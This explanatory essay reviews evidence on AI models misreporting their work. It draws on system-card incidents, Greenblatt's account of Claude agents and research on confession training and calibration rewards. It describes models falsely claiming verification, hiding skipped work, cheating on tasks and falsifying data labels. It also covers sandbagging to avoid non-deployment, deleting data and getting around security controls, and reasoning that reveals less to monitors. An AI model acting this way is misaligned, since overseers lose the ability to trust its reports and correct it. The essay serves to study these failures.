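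OpenAI reused its deception measures from model to model and added to them. In the GPT-5.4 card, it added measures of requests for unnecessary confirmation and of the use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, both of which it had seen in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour were more common in ordinary conversations than with GPT-5.4, and others less common. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details caused false alarms. For instance, if the process had removed a name from the user's message, a grader might mistake the same name in the reply for a fabrication.

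A separate test used conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported improvements in both categories. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented completed work about 30% less often. These are relative changes, so a 30% fall could mean a drop from 100 cases per 100,000 replies to 70, or from 10 to 7.

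Both falls are smaller than the factor of 1.5 at which the forecasts became more reliable. A 30% fall is a change by a factor of 1.43, and a 10% fall is a change by a factor of 1.11. OpenAI compared two simulations, which removes the errors they share, but the simulated rates for GPT-5.5 still typically differed from its real ones by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI also called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1, and it didn't correct for testing many categories at once. Of the 20 categories in the study of GPT-5.4, 11 concerned misaligned behaviour and nine banned content. If nothing had changed in 11 independent categories, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The fall in false claims of completion is moderate evidence of improvement, and the fall in concealed uncertainty is weaker evidence.

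### The equation that GPT-5.6 Sol had not computed

The same card describes an incident from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. A summary from OpenAI's monitor described this statement as knowingly false. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script set the result equal to the known target instead of obtaining it from the integral.

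This is a false claim of checking, the third step on the scale of concealment. The evidence is stronger than for most such claims because the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The claim may also come close to the fourth step, but the published summary doesn't show why the model made the change. A model might write "verified" to mislead the draft's readers, or because a finished draft would normally contain a verified equation. The claim could have misled anyone who read only the draft, but not someone who read the script, and OpenAI's monitor caught it.

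OpenAI says it has also seen the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. The company suspects persistence is part of the cause, because GPT-5.6 Sol pursues goals for longer than GPT-5.5 when set to reason at length. The effect can be stronger when the instructions emphasise persistence. This explanation doesn't involve approval, although a model that persists until its work looks finished may be responding to rewards for finished-looking work.

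Incidents like this can still happen when false claims of completion become less common, because the rate hasn't fallen to zero. The fall and the incident also come from different kinds of use. The 30% fall was in ChatGPT conversations, and the incident came from OpenAI's internal use, where long coding tasks are common. In simulations of that work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission or getting around security controls, more often than GPT-5.5.

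An overall average can hide such a difference. Suppose 95% of a model's tasks are ordinary chats and 5% are long coding tasks.

| False reports per 1,000 tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 10 | 7 |
| Long coding tasks | 20 | 30 |
| All tasks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The overall rate falls by more than a fifth even though the new model is 50% worse at long coding tasks. Someone who uses the model only for coding would rightly disagree that it had become more honest.

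OpenAI rates the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and describes overstating confidence or success as usually low in severity. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that its human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4, though it was developing ways to flag unusual milder cases for them. Most exaggerated reports of success would therefore not reach a human reviewer. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means that a low rate of severe misbehaviour is weak evidence that an agent's reports are usually reliable.

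GPT-5.5 had shown a related problem in internal coding tasks, where it more often acted as though existing work was its own. OpenAI rated nearly all of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour on these tasks as low-severity, and the rate of severity-3 cases was 0.01%, the same as for GPT-5.4.

### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra, and less readable reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported two tests of what models say about their work. In one, OpenAI chose coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and counted final replies that misrepresented completed actions, access to tools, checks or continuing work. In the other, it set tasks that called for a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and measured how often the model failed to mention that the tool was missing.

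With both models set to reason as much as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to disclose the missing search tool ten times as often. This is a large improvement, but the ratios don't show how often Astra still misreports. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour.

It then replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models.

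| Share of tasks the monitor flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The top row is based on 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. OpenAI calls the prevalence of this behaviour very low, which is fair for severe cases, but Astra got a milder flag on about one task in seven. The milder flags also cover behaviour other than false reports, though deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that became less common.

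It is less clear how much of the fall in flags reflects better behaviour. The monitor judged these tasks by reading the chain of thought, where OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things. A model that concealed problems just as often but wrote less about it there would also get fewer flags.

GPT-5.6 had already shown a sign of this. In tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that the model often treated the failure as temporary in its reasoning, or even planned to be open about it. Its final reply might still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 had more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though the work had succeeded, which made it easier for a monitor that saw only the reasoning to catch this behaviour.

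The coding and search tests avoid this problem because they assess the final reply. They are the best evidence in the card that Astra reports its work more honestly. However, Astra may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. That makes suspicion a less likely explanation, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay about the card, disputes whether some of the apparent improvement is good news.

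Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. When a human asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

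Repeating a false claim under questioning is more serious than leaving something out of a summary. But the effect of the welfare explanation suggests that the falsification depended on what was at stake in the project, and nothing in the experiment links it to a wish for approval. Apollo also warned that the low rate was weak evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI linked this to the model's ethical doubts about the work, not to a wish for approval.

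### A user's account of Claude Opus

In April 2026, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he had been using on long and difficult projects. Much of this work was research or programming that was hard to check automatically. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he writes that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

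When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to leave out the parts that were harder to do and to verify. Its reports contained long lists of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, which made the work look complete.

In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote a plan and added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model wrote in its report that the old versions "remain for backward compatibility", which was true but obscured that it hadn't converted the program. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it replied that it hadn't.

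Greenblatt found the same readiness to admit omissions elsewhere. If he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically answered at once that it had not. In another case, a model set up some new computers with a script that returned errors, then reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt discovered the problem and asked about it, the model's answer showed that it had detected the script's failure.

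Such a report can mislead a user who doesn't question it, though the model admits the truth when asked directly. By contrast, o3 tended to defend its inventions. OpenAI's confessions method, which rewards a model for reporting its own shortcuts separately, aims to get such admissions without the user having to ask.

### Reports that convince other models

Greenblatt found that having a second model review the first model's work helped, particularly on straightforward tasks. But some reviewers accepted reports that claimed far more than the work had achieved, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had made more progress.

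In one project, several agents worked separately on improving a numerical score. Greenblatt asked another model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored well by cheating, but the model's summary didn't make this clear, so he wasted time having it refine the combination. When he asked directly, the model immediately said there had been cheating.

An agent that set up its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that led to a less critical review. When a reviewer objected that part of the task was missing, the agent would call that part future work or cite time limits that didn't exist. It was much more responsive when a human user only hinted at the same problem.

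To stop agents finishing early, Greenblatt made them work through a checklist. The software wouldn't let an agent exit until it had written a set phrase, such as one saying it had thoroughly completed the task. Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote the phrase when it wasn't true, and Greenblatt calls this clearly a lie. That description is reasonable if the phrase counts as a statement to the user, but the model may have treated it only as the text required to exit.

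He says elsewhere that he hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. Most of his examples belong on the second or third step of the scale, because the models implied in their reports that work was complete or sound when they had information suggesting otherwise.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", which means trying to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes from a mixture of habits that worked well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models have a single plan to deceive people.

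He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. A grader may notice a failed attempt more easily than a missing one. If so, training can reward a model for skipping the part where it might visibly fail and not reporting that it skipped it.

Here is how that could work with made-up scores. A task has an easy part, which the model can always do, and a hard part, which it can do 40% of the time. The grader gives 1 point if everything appears complete, 0.5 if it sees that the hard part failed or the model admits skipping it, and 0 if it catches the model making a false claim. Let d be the chance that the grader catches a false claim.

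| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries the hard part and reports the result | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Skips it and says so | 0.50 |
| Skips it and implies that it is done | 1 − d |

The false claim scores best whenever d, the chance that the grader catches it, is below 0.3. If the grader catches one false claim in ten, the model averages 0.9 by making them, more than it can get through honest effort. If a program can reliably check the hard part, d is close to 1 and the false claim scores worst. Claiming work that wasn't done is a version of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described.

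The explanation fits Greenblatt's observation that the problems were worst on tasks that were hard to check automatically. It would also explain why the models rarely volunteered doubts about their own work, if doing so had mainly drawn graders' attention to faults. But he didn't observe how Anthropic trained the models or graded their work, and he describes the idea as speculative.

Some of the behaviour has other possible causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long attempts, or cut off those that ran out of room and marked them as failures. That could explain why a model stops early, but not why its report doesn't mention the unfinished work.

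Even if he is right about the grading, the grader may not have been a person. His account is therefore evidence about what imperfect grading can teach a model, and only indirect evidence about the effects of human approval.

### Lack of ability or misalignment?

A model that leaves a problem out of its report may be hiding it or may have missed it. Greenblatt acknowledges that many of his examples could be either. One model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. The model presented a neat sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but identified the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

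The model may not have known about the flaw before the second question, which also gave it a new task. A person can proofread a page without noticing an error that they would find if told to look for one. The failed setup script is better evidence of misreporting, because the error messages were in the output and it took no special insight to see that they mattered. The unmentioned cheating falls in between. A model may leave cheating out of a description of someone else's work because it doesn't realise what the user most wants to know, but it has less excuse for leaving out its own.

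Greenblatt's comparison of the two models also suggests that ability matters. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window (one million tokens instead of 200,000). Opus 4.6 still tended to stop early, but usually only after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

On the other hand, he saw more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6, which cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task. He had started giving the models harder tasks at about the time of its release, so he couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to the model. When building software to exploit a security flaw, for example, an agent may reasonably simulate part of the attack while it works on the rest, but some agents presented mostly simulated results as full successes. They may have lacked the skill to finish the real attack, but they could still have said which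 parts were simulated.

### One user's experience and Anthropic's tests

In Anthropic's own tests, however, Claude Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 on prompts that refer to a tool or an attachment that isn't there. These prompts test whether the model invents the tool's output or the attachment's contents. As with OpenAI's missing images, the correct behaviour is clear and easy for a grader to recognise.

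That ease of checking also keeps the tests from settling the disagreement. If apparent-success-seeking comes from grading that misses exaggerated reports, a developer should be able to fix it first where exaggeration is easy to detect. A model might learn to say that an attachment is missing but still overstate how thoroughly it has done a week's worth of research.

Working only from public information, Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview behaved somewhat better than its predecessors, but not hugely better. Anthropic had called it the company's best-aligned model on essentially every dimension the company could measure. Greenblatt pointed out that the model still reward hacked about 20% of the time on impossible tasks when the instructions clearly forbade it, similar to earlier models. He also argued that developers improve what they measure, and that commercial incentives could lead them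 to understate problems.

His evidence has weaknesses that a developer's tests don't. He didn't count how often most of the problems occurred or compare models on the same tasks. He ran agents for long periods without supervision, on projects near the limit of their abilities, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see fewer problems. Other users had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less, though they found it less capable on loosely specified tasks.

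Still, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card supports an important part of Greenblatt's account. OpenAI found fewer false claims of completion in ordinary conversations, but saw fabricated results and more severe misbehaviour in its internal coding work. A model can look honest in short, easily checked exchanges and be less reliable on the long projects he describes. The agreement is limited because the models come from different developers and OpenAI's severe cases included many actions other than false reports.

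In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

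These forecasts are for tasks as hard for next year's models as his projects were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. To test them, someone would have to give a newer model harder projects than his and compare its reports with what it had actually done. Honest completion of his old projects wouldn't be enough to confirm the forecasts.

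## Rewarding admission: OpenAI's confessions and rewards for calibration

Greenblatt's agents often admitted what they had skipped once he asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to make such admissions in a separate report, which can't affect the reward for its answer. Other researchers have made the admission part of the answer by having the model state its confidence and rewarding it when that figure is accurate.

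### A second report with its own reward

After the model has answered, the developer sends a system message asking for a confession about that answer. The report has three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
2. an analysis of whether it followed each one;
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used the confession step in 25% of the training. A separate reward model scored each confession on whether it listed all the objectives, judged compliance accurately and covered the uncertainties.

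That score applied only to the confession. If the model cheated on a coding task and fooled the main grader, it kept the reward for its answer and could earn a second reward by admitting it had cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in.

The confession grader doesn't need a label showing whether the answer really complied, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks, which often lack one. If developers could always detect violations, they could simply penalise the answers that contain them.

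### When admitting a failure pays

A model that can fool the main grader might also learn to fool the confession grader. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because telling the truth is easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a program that only looks right. If a program the grader accepts earns 1 point, cheating averages 0.5 points and an honest attempt averages 0.1, so training favours cheating.

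Now suppose that a false denial would also fool the confession grader half the time. Let v be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission. The average reward is v for admitting and 0.5 for denying, so admitting gets more reward whenever v is above 0.5.

Barak and colleagues expect v to be high for two reasons. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, such as the line of code that fakes the result. Checking that line is also easier for the grader than searching the whole program for faults.

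The argument works only if the two rewards are separate. With v set at 0.9, a made-up figure, these are the average totals for a model that has tried to cheat:

| What the confession does | Separate rewards | Admission forfeits the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Denies cheating | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Admits cheating | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

If the model lost its first reward by admitting that it cheated, it would earn more by denying it. Even if the grader accepted every honest admission, the two options would only earn the same reward. ML Safety Newsletter therefore warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal.

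The incentive also depends on how often the grader catches a false denial. An invented birthday may leave no evidence, unlike faked code, so a grader that doesn't know the date might accept "the answer is accurate" almost every time. The model would then gain little by admitting that it had guessed.

### Twelve evaluations

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating, breaking instructions and hallucinating. These tasks were unlike those in the confession training. OpenAI reports that, averaged over the evaluations, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. That total includes answers with nothing to confess, so the figure makes the method look more reliable than it is.

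*OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It* (Mitra, 2026) reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed about 74% of the time on average. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

Mitra gives rates for eight of them. The last column is the share of answers with misbehaviour multiplied by the share of those in which the model didn't confess.

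| Evaluation | Answers with misbehaviour | Of those, confessed | Missed, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 14.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cheating on an impossible task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks | 19.7% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| Hallucination about people | 38.0% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| Hallucination, general knowledge | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 17.1% | 80.4% | 3.4% |
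| Secretly breaking a rule | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Following ordinary instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The bottom row shows why the choice of denominator matters. The model left a failure unconfessed in only 3.3% of all its answers, but those were more than three-quarters of the answers in which it failed. The impossible task was to write a script that ran in essentially no time. The model cheated in nine out of ten answers to that task and admitted it every time.

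On the two hallucination tests, the model confessed to about four in five of its false answers. That doesn't prove it was uncertain when it wrote them. Asking for a confession also prompts the model to look for faults, so it may detect a weak answer only on the second look.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for all five hallucination evaluations together, as shares of all answers:

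| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, and the 2.9% looks too low. If Mitra's two hallucination tests are among the five, the average would be at least 3.3% even if the model had missed nothing on the other three. If the missing 4.7 points should be added to the 2.9%, the model confessed to about 84% of its hallucinations, which is close to Mitra's rates.

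The model also confessed to hallucinating in about one in five of the answers where it hadn't. Some of these answers may have been correct guesses, for which admitting doubt would be appropriate even though the evaluation counts it as a mistake.

Other confessions may be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to hallucinating citations on 8 of 40 questions about that habit, although nobody had trained it to hallucinate them. Two Qwen models each did so on one question. A confession is therefore a reason to check an answer, but a developer who treated it as proof of a fault would sometimes penalise good work.

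### Fooling a grader about word counts

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words.

During training, the model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence, whatever the real count was. The grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. When OpenAI judged the answers with a stronger evaluator, it found that their true accuracy had fallen while apparent accuracy had risen.

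The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, the model admitted getting the counts wrong in nearly 100% of the cases where it had done so. In the chef example, it reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and had labelled each sentence, but had not met the requirement.

This is direct evidence that a model can hide a failure in its answer and report it elsewhere. The false labels belong on the third step of the scale of concealment because they present inexact counts as exact. In its private reasoning for the letter, the model wrote that the counts "may not be exact", but it left this sign of doubt out of the answer. The published excerpt contains no plan to fool anyone, and the reward alone could explain why the labels spread.

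The experiment shows less clearly what made the confessions more accurate, because OpenAI didn't run a version that trained the answers in the same way without training the confessions. A model that has learned to use a trick might become better at describing it even if its confessions aren't rewarded.

### Mistakes that a model can't confess

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This fits the evidence that some false answers look much like true ones inside a network. It also limits what the method can do about hallucinations. According to Mitra, confession training didn't improve results on the two hallucination tests in the table, and may have made them slightly worse. The researchers say this is because a model with a mistaken belief is likely to repeat it in the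 confession.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This makes the confessions more useful. But the model may have become more thorough without becoming more honest, since the earlier confessions weren't necessarily attempts to hide anything.

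Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, in which the model took a test after learning that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. They matter for the fourth step on the scale, concealment chosen to mislead, because the model admitted what it did but left out why.

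The report's fixed form is another weakness. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer honestly about the objectives on its list and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought might reveal such a problem. When they gave confessions to an automated monitor, it often did worse than a monitor that read the chain of thought, although in some cases the confessions helped. The tests were a poor match for confessions, because they measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, while confessions report broken instructions.

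One advantage of confessions over reading the chain of thought is that they still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning first. This could become important if models' reasoning becomes less revealing, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

A confession discloses a failure but does not prevent it. The user still gets the original answer, with its false labels or invented date, and learns of the problem only if the developer requests a confession and passes it on. Confessions can therefore reduce what a model hides from its developer and still leave the user misled.

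Training a model to confess also risks changing its ordinary answers, since the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter can't change those answers, so developers could make the reporter as suspicious as they liked.

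OpenAI called its work on confessions a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that the method could run across all of OpenAI's training tasks and that they hoped to test it at a larger scale. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has since used confessions to train a released model.

### The Brier score

To warn the user directly, a model can state its confidence in the answer itself. The developer then needs a reward that is highest when the stated figure is honest. One such reward comes from the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. If q is the stated confidence, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

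Brier score = (q − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer's true chance of being right is p. The average score is then:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides multiply out to q² − 2pq + p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and the term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Stating the true probability therefore gives the lowest average score. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57.

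The term p(1 − p) creates a problem, though. It is zero when p is zero, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The average reward is p minus the average Brier score, which simplifies to:

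p² − (q − p)²

The model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

### Calibration without losing accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They rewarded one version only for right answers and gave another the combined reward. They tested both on new questions of the same kind and on six other benchmarks, including SimpleQA and school maths.

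| | Before training | Correctness reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On the same kind of question, the combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, a sign that the model almost always reported near-total certainty, as Llama did in Leng and colleagues' experiment. The correctness reward gave an AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the combined reward.

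The comparison slightly favours the combined reward, because the other version had never been trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore also trained a separate classifier to predict when that version was right. On the same kind of question, the classifier's ECE was 0.07, nearly as good as the combined reward's 0.03, but on the other tests it was 0.24. Using the classifier also requires running a second large model.

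They checked whether the improvement came only from telling the model to reason about its uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the version trained for correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the instruction, the version trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain.

Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the expected calibration error was still 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could assign high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

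### Rewards that pay for giving up

A small change to such a reward can undo its benefits. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations a model can game by answering wrongly on purpose or declining to answer. One example doubles the weight on the Brier score. With honest confidence, the average reward is then:

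p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half. A model can earn 0 by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence, so it does better by giving up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. The table shows the average reward for honest confidence under three versions.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Point for a right answer, normal weight | Point for a right answer, double weight |
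|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Gives up, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, with three billion parameters, on questions like those in Damani and colleagues' experiment. These are its accuracies at three levels of difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
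| With Brier score, normal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier score, double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The normal weight had little effect on accuracy. Doubling the weight reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model choosing to give up where it was least likely to succeed. By the end of training, the models that gamed their rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

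The theory doesn't predict exactly when this happens. On one set of maths problems, double weight barely changed accuracy, even on hard questions, which a model trained for correctness got right only 32% of the time. On another set, it cut accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained for correctness had got 53% of the easy questions right. On that set, even one of the rewards that in theory can't be gamed reduced accuracy on easy questions to 33%.

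Whether giving up is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Answering "Unknown" conceals nothing, and for many users it would be better than a confident guess with a 30% chance of being right. It counts as reward hacking here because the developer wanted the model's best answer and an honest confidence figure, which would tell the user more. Tan and colleagues also show that averaging the penalties in Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics over many thresholds produces rewards that models can't game this way.

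A developer can also choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. The Brier score penalises confidence that is 20 points too high and 20 points too low equally. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise one more than the other, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. Where users rarely check answers, a developer might reasonably prefer a model that slightly understates its confidence.

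### Confidence in what the grader will accept

Both studies mainly used questions with an answer key, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have none. If a rater decides whether an answer counts as right, the Brier score rewards the model for predicting the rater's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors may affect the confidence a model learns to state.

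Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and raters accept every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The chance that they accept this answer is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 65%. A model rewarded for calibration against their verdicts would therefore score best by stating 65% confidence, which overstates the chance that the answer is right by 35 percentage points.
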